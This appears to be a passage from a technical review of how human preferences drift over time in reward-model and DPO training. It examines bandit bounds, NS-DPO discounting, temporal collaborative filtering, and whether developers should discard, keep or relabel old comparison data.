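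The average regret per round is therefore proportional to (V/T)^(1/3). This average falls towards zero as T grows if all the change happens early, but if change continues at the same pace, V grows along with T and the average stays the same. A developer facing steady drift therefore can't reduce the remaining error by running the system for longer, and has to collect labels faster instead.

The choice of forgetting method matters less. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that sliding windows, discounting and restarting from scratch at regular intervals all achieve this rate of regret. One of them may still do better on a particular dataset, since the result concerns the worst case and ignores constant factors.

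### When the labels are comparisons

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one wins, as with relative labels. Suk and Agarwal (2023) ask in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* whether a learner can ignore changes that do little harm. Suppose two good answers keep swapping first place by a tiny margin. A learner that stays with either one loses almost nothing, so it shouldn't have to start again after each swap.

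Suk and Agarwal measure an arm's regret in a round as the current best arm's probability of beating it, minus one half. A significant shift occurs once each of the K arms has accumulated regret of at least about √(Kn) over some stretch of n rounds since the last significant shift. They want an algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(K(L + 1)T), where L is the number of significant shifts, without being given L in advance.

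They prove that this is possible, up to logarithmic factors, if the arms can be ranked in every round and the preferences meet two further conditions. Let δ(i, j) be the probability that i beats j, minus one half, and suppose i ranks above j and j above k.

- Strong stochastic transitivity: δ(i, k) is at least as large as both δ(i, j) and δ(j, k).
- The stochastic triangle inequality: δ(i, k) is no larger than δ(i, j) + δ(j, k).

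So the gap between the top and bottom arms must be at least as large as each of the other two gaps, but no larger than their sum. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the gaps between adjacent arms are each 0.23, and the gap between the top and bottom arms is 0.38.

Without both conditions, the goal can't be achieved even if one arm beats or ties with every other arm in each round. Suk and Agarwal prove this with three arms, A, B and C. In half the rounds, chosen at random, A always beats C, while B loses to A by a negligible margin and beats C by the same margin. In the other rounds, the results are reversed. B is always a safe choice because it never loses by more than that margin. But across all rounds, each arm is equally likely to win or lose against any other, so an algorithm can't tell from the labels that B is safe. Another environment,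 in which A is safe, produces the same labels. Any algorithm will therefore have regret of at least T/8 in some such environment, even though no significant shift has occurred.

This example breaks the triangle inequality because A and C differ enormously while B differs only slightly from each. People's judgments could plausibly break it too, though less severely. A judge may barely notice the difference between 200 and 250 words, or between 250 and 300, yet clearly prefer 200 words to 300. The result doesn't apply to circular preferences, because no answer is best.

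Tracking can still work when the conditions fail. In the proof's example, preferences change constantly, so their total variation V grows with T. If V is limited and the learner knows the limit, an earlier algorithm by Saha and Gupta still achieves regret of about V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), but the learner can no longer disregard harmless changes.

The example also shows that pooling old comparisons can hide strong preferences. If each answer wins half the time, the judges may have no preference, or they may have strongly preferred one answer in some periods and the other answer in the rest. The labels' dates can distinguish these explanations if each period lasts long enough to provide many labels, but not if the preference reverses at random from one label to the next.

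Bandit results also depend on control over data collection that developers may not have. A bandit learner chooses which pair to compare next and can return to a pair whenever it detects a possible change. A website that chooses which models to show can do something similar, but a developer with only a finished dataset from 2023 can't choose new comparisons or repeat old ones.

### What preference datasets often lack

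Forgetting by age requires the date of each judgment. Son and colleagues, whose version of DPO discounts old pairs, assume that every pair has a time stamp. But ordinary reward model training needs only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so developers can train a reward model without keeping the dates. The dataset's release date is a poor substitute. If annotators worked on the dataset for two years, a window or discount factor based on its release date would treat their first and last judgments as equally old.

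Detectors also work best with a steady flow of labels, whereas developers often buy them in batches. The batches that Meta used to test its reward models were 25 to 41 days apart. A standard that moved a little each day would seem to jump from one batch to the next, so a developer couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the change was sudden or gradual. The developer could buy labels weekly on the same budget, but small weekly samples take longer to add up to the thousands of labels that a detector needs.

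The third requirement is that old and new prompts overlap. Son and colleagues assume that the distribution of prompts stays fixed, but it clearly changed on Chatbot Arena. Reweighting can correct the mix only for kinds of request that appear in both periods. If a kind of request is missing from recent data, training only on a short recent window drops it altogether, and discounting older labels by a factor of 0.9 per month leaves a three-year-old label with about 2% of its weight.

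Developers can create overlap by putting some saved pairs into each new batch. New prompts and answers then can't explain changes in the labels for those pairs, but this reduces the number of labels needed only modestly. At the 32% reversal rate in the small retest study of remembered information, detecting a fall in a reward model's accuracy from 70% to 68% would take about 6,300 pairs that the same judges label twice, compared with 8,400 fresh pairs in each period.

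## Does discounting old preferences work for language models?

Discounting old preferences helps language models in simulations where most of the old labels have become wrong, but nobody appears to have tested it on preferences with real dates. The main method is non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which Son and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. In those simulations, it predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When preferences changed less drastically, the two methods did about equally well.

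### How NS-DPO works

Son and colleagues start from a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on time:

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

Each training pair has a prompt x, a preferred answer a, a rejected answer b and a time step t. The current step is T, and the training data run from step 1 to T − 1. Estimating a separate reward for every step would leave few labels for each, so NS-DPO estimates only the current reward and treats older labels as weaker evidence about it.

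As in ordinary DPO, the reward is a function of the language model itself. Let h be the lead that the model in training gives to the preferred answer:

h = β log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the penalty strength. Ordinary DPO minimizes the total of −log σ(h) over all pairs. NS-DPO multiplies each pair's term by a discount:

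Loss = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h)

A pair from the latest step has a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, a pair 14 steps older counts about half as much, and one 50 steps older counts 8% as much. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

During training, each pair makes its preferred answer more likely and its rejected answer less likely, with a strength of

β · γ^(T − t − 1) · σ(−h)

The last factor is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. It is 0.88 when the preferred answer trails by 2 and 0.12 when it leads by 2. With β left out, an old pair with a weight of 8% that the model ranks wrongly by 2 has a strength of 0.07, which is less than the 0.12 for a new pair that the model already ranks correctly by 2. With the same weights, if an old label and a new label disagree about the same two answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives the new winner a 93% chance.

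Son and colleagues applied the discount only during preference training. Before that, they trained the model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, without discounting the old ones. All the methods started from the same model, so the comparison between them is fair. But a developer who wants to move away from old preferences would probably have to discount the old answers during imitation training too.

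### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which here means how much less reward the trained model earns than the best model for current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, n is the number of training pairs, and B is the variation budget, a limit on how far the feature weights move in total. Four times as much drift doubles the bound. Halving it takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences don't change.

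The proof splits the error into learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and tracking error, which comes from changes in preferences. To get the bound, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

The formula gives a γ of 1 when nothing changes and a lower γ as the drift grows. In the simplest simulation, which has 8 features and about 100 time steps, the weights move a total distance of about 3.1, so γ is 0.94.

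The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- The features and weights have limited size, and each set of preferences corresponds to one set of weights.
- The developer knows B in advance.
- The starting model's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.
- Every time step has a minimum number of pairs and no more than a maximum number.
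- The prompts come from the same distribution throughout.

Real preference data often break the last two, and nobody knows B for real users. The bound is also very loose for a language model, which may have thousands of features. With 4,000 features and 10,000 pairs, d · n^(−1/4) is 400, which is far too large for the bound to be useful for a particular model.

As with the bandit results, a longer history doesn't shrink the bound if preferences keep moving at the same pace.

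### The sliding window

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO without a language model. They simulated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The feature weights stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, shifted smoothly to new values over the middle third, and stayed at those values for the last third. Both NS-DPO and SW-DPO, a sliding-window version, predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary DPO.

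The best window, 33 steps, covered only the period after the change. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy but took longer to train, while windows that included part of the transition did worse. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, which correspond to windows of about 3 and 66 steps. It also trained faster than the best window, which Son and colleagues attribute to the information that remains in old pairs.

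The main advantage of discounting here is that the developer doesn't have to choose γ very precisely. With the right window, SW-DPO eventually did about as well as discounting, but Son and colleagues did not test SW-DPO on a language model.

### Tests on a language model

For the remaining experiments, they used the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and three datasets with artificial changes.

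The first dataset contains survey questions about global issues, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Son and colleagues turned these shares into comparisons. If 40% of Americans chose one answer and 20% chose another, the first was preferred with a probability of two-thirds. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the time steps, then moved gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion and stayed there. On new questions, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final country's preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. If the test labels were also random draws from these probabilities, even a perfect model would get many wrong.

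Replacing American respondents with German ones changes the composition of the sample, so a developer who had recorded each respondent's country could train on the German answers without discounting any of them for age.

The second dataset uses 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. One reward model, PairRM, chose the winners before a set date, and another, ArmoRM, chose them afterwards. Son and colleagues varied the date of this switch and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When most labels flipped shortly before the present, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. NS-DPO was more accurate than guessing (50%) in every setting, though not necessarily by much.

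For the third dataset, they took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and switched the labels from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. The two goals conflict when, for example, somebody asks how to rob a store. Across the second and third datasets, NS-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO reached 20 points after a sudden change. It was over 10 points when the labels of the third dataset changed gradually. (The published formula for the gradual change has the two rewards the wrong way round in the middle third, presumably a misprint.)

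All these results measure whether the model ranks existing answers correctly. Son and colleagues did not ask judges to compare new answers written by the trained models, so the experiments do not show whether users would notice the difference.

### Putting the date in the prompt

A model could in principle learn how preferences depend on time if its training data included when people gave each label. Son and colleagues tested this on the survey data by adding the time step to every prompt and training with ordinary DPO. This variant, tDPO, did no better than DPO without the time step.

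They don't explain why. The model had to learn from about 100 pairs per time step that steps 70 to 100 belonged together, then apply this in the test to step 101, which it had never seen. A larger model with real dates and more data might do better, so this one test is weak evidence against the idea.

### How extreme were the changes?

The share of training labels that contradict current preferences is the share of labels that flip when preferences change times the share of data from before the change. If 90% of labels flip and 80% of the data predate the change, 72% of the training labels are wrong. The table gives this share for Son and colleagues' UltraFeedback settings, followed by results without discounting and with discounting at γ = 0.95.

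| Labels that flip | 50% of data are old | 65% of data are old | 80% of data are old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% → 4% | 33% → 8% | 40% → 18% |
| 70% | 35% → 5% | 46% → 11% | 56% → 25% |
| 90% | 45% → 6% | 59% → 15% | 72% → 32% |
| 100% | 50% → 7% | 65% → 16% | 80% → 35% |

Discounting reduces the wrong labels' share of the total weight to well below half in every case. This explains why NS-DPO did so much better in the most extreme settings, where ordinary DPO trained on more wrong labels than right ones.

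Son and colleagues report that ordinary DPO matched NS-DPO when 70% or fewer of the labels flipped. But on the Helpful-Harmless data, even with 70% of the labels flipped, NS-DPO did better than ordinary DPO as the change came closer to the present. So the timing of the change matters as well as its size.

A rough calculation shows when discounting is worth its cost. If a share e of N labels is wrong at random, the labels are worth about N(1 − 2e)² correct ones. With γ at 0.95, the 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs have an effective sample size of about 3,850. Suppose the change came halfway through the data:

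- If 5% of labels flip, the full dataset is worth about 9,000 correct labels and the discounted one 3,800.
- If 90% flip, the full dataset is worth about 100 and the discounted one 2,900.

The two are equal when about 42% of labels flip. A gentler discount of 0.99 starts to help at about 14%. The calculation doesn't show how many labels a model needs, and ordinary DPO may have done well at 70% because the equivalent of 900 correct labels was already enough.

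Preferences on Chatbot Arena seem to have changed much less than in the simulations, since Chen and colleagues found no trend in the stronger model's share of wins in 2024. If 90% of those choices had reversed, the share would have fallen from 66.5% to about 37%. A random reversal of 6% would have lowered it by about 2 points, roughly the study's margin of error. Some changes may have offset each other, but a reversal on the scale of the simulations is very unlikely.

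The case for discounting is stronger if the changes affect one recognizable kind of comparison. Suppose a tenth of all pairs differ mainly in length, and judges reverse their preference on these pairs after 80% of the data has been collected. The outdated labels are only 8% of the total, but they are 80% of the labels on those pairs. If the model can recognize these pairs, ordinary DPO will learn the old preference about length. With γ at 0.95, old labels have only about 35% of the weight, so NS-DPO will learn the new one. This could improve overall accuracy by up to 10 points, although the model would learn less from the other nine-tenths of the data, where preferences hadn't changed.

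### Choosing the discount factor

In the Helpful-Harmless experiments with a sudden change, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, t_c:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_c)

For a change at step 81, γ is about 0.76, so NS-DPO gives all the labels from before the change a combined 0.4% of the weight. A developer who knew the date of the change could instead drop the old pairs and keep 3,000 pairs with correct labels, whereas discounting gives an effective sample size of about 1,090. Testing this alternative on the language model would have shown whether discounting adds anything when the date is known.

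The UltraFeedback experiments are more realistic in this respect, because γ was 0.95 regardless of when preferences changed. They also include a test with no change, in which NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm when there is little or no drift.

That conclusion may not hold for human labels. The labels came from a reward model, which always gives the same answer the same score, so they had none of the inconsistency of human judges, and 3,850 of them may have been enough. With noisier labels, losing more than half of the effective sample would reduce accuracy more. The test set also had only 500 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to hide a small loss.

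### The missing test on real dates

More recent work also relies on artificial drift. *PEARL* (2026) proposes a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences and tests it in a simulation where users' rewards reverse over three rounds and then stay fixed for seven. The method finished 3.6 points ahead of a simple greedy one. *PEARL* leaves out continuous drift on the grounds that real preferences settle after a period of change. That may be true of individual users, but rejections on Chatbot Arena kept rising for more than a year.

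To test discounting on real dates, a developer would train models on judgments up to a certain month, with and without discounting, and compare how well they predict the following month's judgments. The developer would have to choose γ using only the earlier months, since nobody knows the date of a future change. The comparison should also include models trained only on recent data.

Keswani and colleagues collected suitable data on a small scale in their kidney-allocation study, where 132 participants completed all five sessions of 60 comparisons each. A researcher could train a model on each person's first four sessions, with different values of γ, and test it on the fifth. Keswani and colleagues mention NS-DPO as one possible response to changing preferences but did not try it.

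The best γ would probably differ between people. Keswani and colleagues classified 147 of 404 participants as stable in both their repeated answers and the models fitted to their choices, and discounting would mostly waste those people's data. Another 153 were unstable in both. If their preferences were changing, the sessions closest to the fifth session should predict it better than earlier ones do. If their answers were just inconsistent, all the previous sessions should predict it about equally well, and discounting would make the model worse.

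### Learning current preferences from a few examples

Instead of discounting old data, a developer could give the model a few recent judgments each time it makes a prediction. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models on choices by many kinds of people. Given some comparisons labelled by a new person, such a model predicts that person's next choice without further training. The same approach could work when preferences change, because the developer would only have to replace the old examples with new ones. Recent examples also show current preferences directly, unlike a date in the prompt.

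Sun and colleagues argue that examples with binary labels, which record only which answer won, are not enough. Their proof covers a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) with a single simplified layer. For each example, this model takes the difference between the two answers' features and reverses its sign if the second answer won. It then averages these differences and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix to estimate the person's feature weights.

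The trouble is that the average doesn't rise in proportion to the weights. Suppose there is only one feature, and the two answers always differ by one unit. With many examples, the average approaches tanh(θ/2), where θ is the person's true weight and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. A multiplier of 2.16 is right for a weight of 1 but too small for larger ones:

| True weight | Average from examples | Estimated weight | True chance that the favoured answer wins | Predicted chance |
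|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 98% | 89% |

More examples don't reduce the error, because it comes from the fixed multiplier. With several features, the multiplier can also distort their relative importance and so lead the model to predict the wrong winner.

Sun and colleagues' proof is too narrow to support their claim that adaptation from binary labels is "fundamentally impossible", even for more powerful transformers. Each true weight in the table gives a different average, so a model that could apply a curve instead of a fixed multiplier would recover the weight exactly. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training can also recover the weights from binary labels, given enough varied comparisons.

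Their solution is to record how long each person takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. If a choice counts as +1 or −1, this gives

- average choice = tanh(Δ/2)
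- average time = tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ)

Dividing the first by the second gives 2Δ, which is proportional to the reward difference, so a fixed matrix now works. The method needs averages over several people with the same preferences, because individual response times vary a lot.

The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly. "Familiar" people resemble those in the training data, and "new" people do not.

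| Test | Familiar, choices only | New, choices only | Familiar, with times | New, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, one-layer model | 93.6 | 78.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Simulated people, GPT-2 | 92.5 | 69.4 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Real food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

Response times made a large difference for new simulated people, but Sun and colleagues had generated those times with the same psychological model that their method assumes. The food choices are a harder test because they come from an experiment, in which 42 people chose between two options that each offered one of two foods at random. Response times raised accuracy by 7.4 points with 16 examples from new people, but by only 2.4 points with four.

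These tests involve new people rather than the same people at a later date, so they show how well a model adapts to a composition change, not to preference drift. Response times would also be harder to interpret for chat answers than for foods, where a quick choice suggests a strong preference, because people may choose quickly between two answers only because both are short. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be difficult to collect, and a developer can't add them to an old dataset that recorded only the choices.

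## Should old data be discarded, kept or relabelled?

Old comparisons are usually worth keeping to train a reward model, while recent ones are better for training a language model directly with DPO. Meta has described dividing its data this way, but because its models' answers had changed, not because people's standards had. Discarding old data is riskiest for rare kinds of request, which may be missing from recent batches. Relabelling a pair takes about as much human effort as collecting a new comparison, so it makes sense only for selected pairs.

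### What developers have done

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models about once a week for five weeks. Crowdworkers compared answers from the newest chat models, and the team added these comparisons to all the earlier ones. It then trained new reward models and new chat models on the combined data, instead of continuing to train the existing ones.

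Anthropic compared two reward models trained on datasets of about the same size. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of answers by an early model. The other learned from a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages, in which the answers got progressively better. Anthropic then trained a chat model with each reward model, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the chat model based on the mixture. This shows that adding new data helped, but not whether keeping the old data did, because the test did not include a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons.

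Dropping the data from the two earlier stages, though, would have removed all 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, which crowdworkers collected by trying to provoke harmful answers. The 22,000 comparisons from the newest stage were all about helpfulness.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's chat model became worse at writing rhyming lines after Meta dropped some old training data. The data came from rejection sampling, in which the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt and Meta trained the next version to imitate the one that its reward model scored highest. The third version learned only from the second version's answers. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions and reports a considerable improvement, without giving figures. Because models wrote these answers, the episode is only indirect evidence about old human judgments.

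*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each of six rounds, Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data available but used only the latest batches for DPO. These batches came from various capabilities, such as coding, so DPO may have used an older batch for a capability with no new data. For both uses, Meta discarded pairs whose winner annotators considered only slightly or marginally better, which removed many of the close comparisons that a change in taste is most likely to reverse.

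Nie and colleagues followed a similar pattern with Meta's character chat model in 2024 and 2025. They trained each reward model on every batch collected so far, but rebuilt their rejection-sampling data from recent conversations for each new version. Although they also mixed in training data from Llama 3.1 to preserve general skills, version 7 still scored lower than the Llama baseline on competition mathematics (50.5% against 68.0%) and short programming problems (66.6% against 86.0%).

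### Why reward models and DPO need different data

A reward model has to score any answer the language model might write, including bad ones. Old comparisons still help, because a fault that judges noticed in 2023 may reappear in a new answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, and old comparisons affect it only through the scores those answers get.

DPO trains the language model on the recorded answers themselves. At the start of training, the model is identical to its starting version, so the lead h in the DPO loss is zero and every pair gets the same factor of σ(0) = 0.5, even if the model would never write either answer. If the current model writes far better answers than either one in a pair from 2023, training on that pair mostly teaches it to rank two answers that it wouldn't give. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* similarly favours recent batches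 because they better match the answers of the model in training.

This argument would hold even if every judge from 2023 made the same choices today. Preference drift is a separate problem that affects both uses.

Sometimes the developer knows exactly what has changed. After version 12 of Meta's character model overused emojis, Nie and colleagues adjusted both the annotation guidelines and the training data. In such a case, a developer could drop or relabel only the old pairs that differ mainly in their emojis and keep the rest at full weight.

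### Separating lasting taste from passing effects

Giving older data less weight has not yet been tested on chat preferences with real dates, but it has been tested on film ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) reduced the weight of older ratings exponentially, trying various rates of decay on more than 100 million dated Netflix ratings from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. The test ratings came later than each customer's training ratings. Predictions improved as the decay became weaker and were best with no decay.

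Customers' tastes changed over those years, but old ratings still contained information about lasting tastes and about which films appeal to the same people. Discounting old ratings lost this information along with the outdated information. Each customer also supplied little data, rating an average of 208 films out of 17,770 according to a later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*.

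Koren modelled the changes instead. In its basic form, the predicted rating of film i by user u is

μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is the user's tendency to rate high or low, and b_i is how far the film's ratings are above or below average. The list q_i describes the film's characteristics, and p_u describes how much the user likes each of them. In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 stars less than the average user. Before accounting for Joe's particular tastes, the model predicts he will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars.

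Koren's model allows for changes over time in how generously each user rates, how highly each film is rated and what each user likes, but it keeps each film's characteristics fixed because films themselves don't change. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes his model of a user's taste as the sum of a stationary part, a gradual change and an adjustment for each day. If another member of the household rates some films one Saturday, that day's adjustment can account for the difference without distorting the estimate of the user's lasting taste.

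The time-varying biases account for changes in how people use the scale. In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Lecture slides from UC San Diego attribute the jump to a change in Netflix's interface. Without a term for such a change, a model might treat the higher ratings as a sign that customers liked the films they rated in 2004 more than similar films they rated in 2003.

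These methods were central to the winning entry in the Netflix competition. That entry reduced the typical error from 0.95 stars to 0.86, though it also used many other ideas.

Pairwise data need only part of Koren's model. If the same user compares films i and j on the same day, the predicted difference between their ratings is

(b_i − b_j) + (q_i − q_j) · p_u

The average μ and the user's bias b_u cancel, just as the acceptance threshold does in a comparison of two chat answers. An interface change that raises all ratings equally therefore needs no correction. Taste doesn't cancel, so this is the part of the model to carry over. In a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of attributes, the weights at time t could be

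w_t = w_lasting + w_trend · (t − t₀) + w_day

where t₀ is a reference date. The developer would fit all three parts to the whole dataset. If people value accuracy as much as ever, the trend for accuracy will be close to zero, and old comparisons will still help to estimate its weight. If their liking for long answers is fading, the trend for length will capture the change. Discounting by age would weaken the old evidence about accuracy just as much as the old evidence about length.

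The film bias b_i is harder to carry over. The average film in the Netflix data has 5,600 ratings, whereas a chat answer may appear in only one comparison, so the model has to estimate its appeal from its attributes. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* also warns that so many time-dependent parameters take a lot of tuning. Still, the structure may have an advantage over putting the date in the prompt, which didn't help DPO in Son and colleagues' test. The structure limits in advance what can change and how, so the model has less to learn from the dates.

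Koren's result seems to conflict with the advice of Valavi and colleagues to discard old data when new data are plentiful. They cite research on search engines that found little evidence that old search data improve the results. Both views can be right if old data are more valuable when new data are scarce. A popular assistant may collect thousands of new comparisons a week for common requests, such as explaining a piece of code, but its situation for rare requests may be closer to Koren's, with little data to spare.

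### Forgetting when nobody has changed their mind

A model can lose an old preference just because it learns from batches one after another. If a developer continues training an existing model on new data alone, training may change weights that the model also uses for other requests, and the new batch has no examples to correct those changes.

Suppose a reward model gives detail a weight of 2 and bulleted lists a weight of −1. It learned the list weight from comparisons of letters, where people dislike lists. A new batch contains only technical questions, and the more detailed answer in each pair is also the one with a list. Judges prefer that answer at a rate that corresponds to a reward gap of 3, but the model predicts a gap of 1, so training raises both weights equally until they reach 3 and 0. For two letters that differ only in a list, the model's predicted chance that the one with the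 list wins rises from 27% to 50%, although the new batch contained no letters.

One remedy is replay, or mixing old examples into the new batch. If the developer adds old pairs of letters that differ only in lists, the weights settle at 4 and −1, which fit both kinds of pair. Meta did something similar when it trained Llama 2 on the best answers from earlier versions of the model along with new ones.

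Another remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for moving away from the old model. The penalty can be heavier for the weights that matter most to old skills. In the example, a heavy penalty on the list weight alone would also lead to weights of about 4 and −1. Regularization doesn't require the old data, but it preserves outdated preferences as strongly as valid ones. With replay, the developer can leave out or relabel old pairs whose labels are out of date.

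Retraining from a common starting point avoids the problem of order, because the model sees old and new data together. Anthropic did this in 2022. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes experiments with three iterations, each of which involved retraining the preference model on all the data so far and restarting the language model from the same initial version. The resulting model beat those trained on a fixed dataset. A model rather than people labelled the data in this simulation, so the experiments did not test what happens when old and new judgments conflict.

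### What discounting does to rare cases

Suppose a developer bought 2,000 comparisons about medicines 36 time steps ago and none since. With a discount factor of 0.95, each now has a weight of 0.95³⁶, or about 0.158, so together they count as much as about 316 new comparisons. If the developer has also collected 1,000 ordinary comparisons at every step from then until now, those have a total weight of about 17,000. The comparisons about medicines make up 5.1% of the dataset but only 1.8% of the total weight.

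This discounting would do little harm if the reward model could learn about medicines separately and train for long enough, because multiplying all 2,000 terms of the loss by 0.158 doesn't move its minimum. But developers often train a reward model in a single pass over the data, as Meta did for Llama 2. The discounted comparisons then move the model only about as far as 316 new ones would.

The reward model also shares parameters between kinds of request, so discounting can reverse what it learns. Suppose 90% of judges want a safety warning in answers about medicines, but only 30% want one in ordinary answers. All 2,000 comparisons about medicines, and 50 of the ordinary comparisons at each step, set an answer with a warning against one without. Labels favouring the warning make up 61% of these comparisons, but only 46% of their total weight after discounting. A reward model that can't tell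 the two kinds of question apart would go from rewarding warnings to penalizing them, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

A simple fix is to measure age separately for each kind of request. The latest batch about medicines would then have a weight of 1, however old it was. A developer can also set quotas. When Nie and colleagues selected conversations for training, they capped each character at 3% of the total and adjusted the sample to meet targets for features such as language and region.

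If a rare case matters enough, the developer can collect more data for it. Meta's character model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and its reward model was biased towards English answers. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added examples of the fault to the chat model's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

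### Asking people to judge old pairs again

Relabelling corrects outdated labels but keeps the old prompts and answers, while collecting new comparisons updates all three. Lambert describes a typical contract for new comparisons as running for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. Relabelling saves the work of finding prompts and generating answers, but people still have to read and compare the answers.

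If a share d of preferences has reversed at random, an old label is about (1 − 2d)² times as informative as a new one, and the best weight for it in training is roughly 1 − 2d.

| Preferences reversed | Value of an old label | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% of a new one | 0.9 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 4% | 0.2 |

The weight of 0.158 for the comparisons about medicines would therefore be right only if about 42% of those preferences had reversed.

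The table also shows why labelling new pairs is usually better than relabelling old ones. If 10% of preferences have reversed, 1,000 old labels are about as useful as 640 new ones. Replacing them with 1,000 new labels on the same pairs adds the equivalent of about 360. Labelling 1,000 new pairs takes the same effort but adds 1,000, because the developer still has the old labels. Keeping both labels for each old pair would narrow the gap, but the answers being compared would still be old.

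A different group of judges will disagree with many labels even if no time has passed. In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only 63% or so of about 320 comparisons. If the researchers had relabelled the whole dataset, more than a third of the labels would probably have changed. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Anthropic suspected that using better models might have altered their expectations.

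To allow for this, a developer can ask the same judges to relabel a mix of old and recent pairs without telling them which are which. If the judges agree with a share A of the recent labels, and a share d of preferences has reversed since the old labels were collected, they should agree with A − (2A − 1) · d of the old ones, by the same reasoning as for people who judge a pair twice. With A at 63%, a reversal of 10% of preferences lowers agreement by only 2.6 percentage points. The formula assumes that old and recent pairs are equally hard to judge, but they may not be. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the comparisons from its earliest stage but only 67% of those from its latest, when the answers were better. If people also agree less on recent pairs, this method will understate the drift. Comparing old and recent pairs with similar reward gaps would reduce the problem.

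Current users could also relabel old pairs, but they would be judging answers to somebody else's request. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The writer may favour an answer because it flatters their views, a reason that a stranger doesn't have. A user who reverses an old label may therefore disagree because they didn't write the prompt, not because standards have changed. The developer would also have to remove personal information before showing anyone the conversation.

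For training, one new label per pair may be enough. In Nie and colleagues' test of annotator agreement, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair matched 71.0% of the unanimous judgments in the test set, and models trained on all three labels or only on unanimous pairs did no better.

### Asking language models to judge old pairs again

A language model can relabel a dataset for much less money than people can, but its labels may be less accurate than the ones they replace. Suppose 20% of the old labels were mistakes when people gave them, and 10% of preferences have since reversed. Then 74% of the old labels match current preferences, including a few that were originally mistakes. New human labels with the same error rate would match 80%. Replacing the old labels with the model's improves the dataset only if more than 74% of the model's labels match current preferences.

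Early model judges would have struggled to do so. In the tests for *Llama 2*, GPT-4 agreed with annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of safety comparisons. Meta's reward models for these two goals scored 63.2% and 64.5%. Part of the disagreement came from close calls. The helpfulness model matched 80.7% of labels when annotators found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they found the difference negligible or were unsure. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the GPT-4 figures are mainly of historical interest.

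A more lasting objection is that a model judge applies standards from its own training data. Suppose 10% of preferences have reversed since 2023, and a judge has learned the 2023 standard perfectly. It would match current preferences on 90% of pairs but be wrong about every pair that the relabelling was supposed to correct. It would also confirm nearly all the old labels, which the developer could mistake for evidence that standards had not changed. Even the newest judge may have this problem, because its training may also include old preference data.

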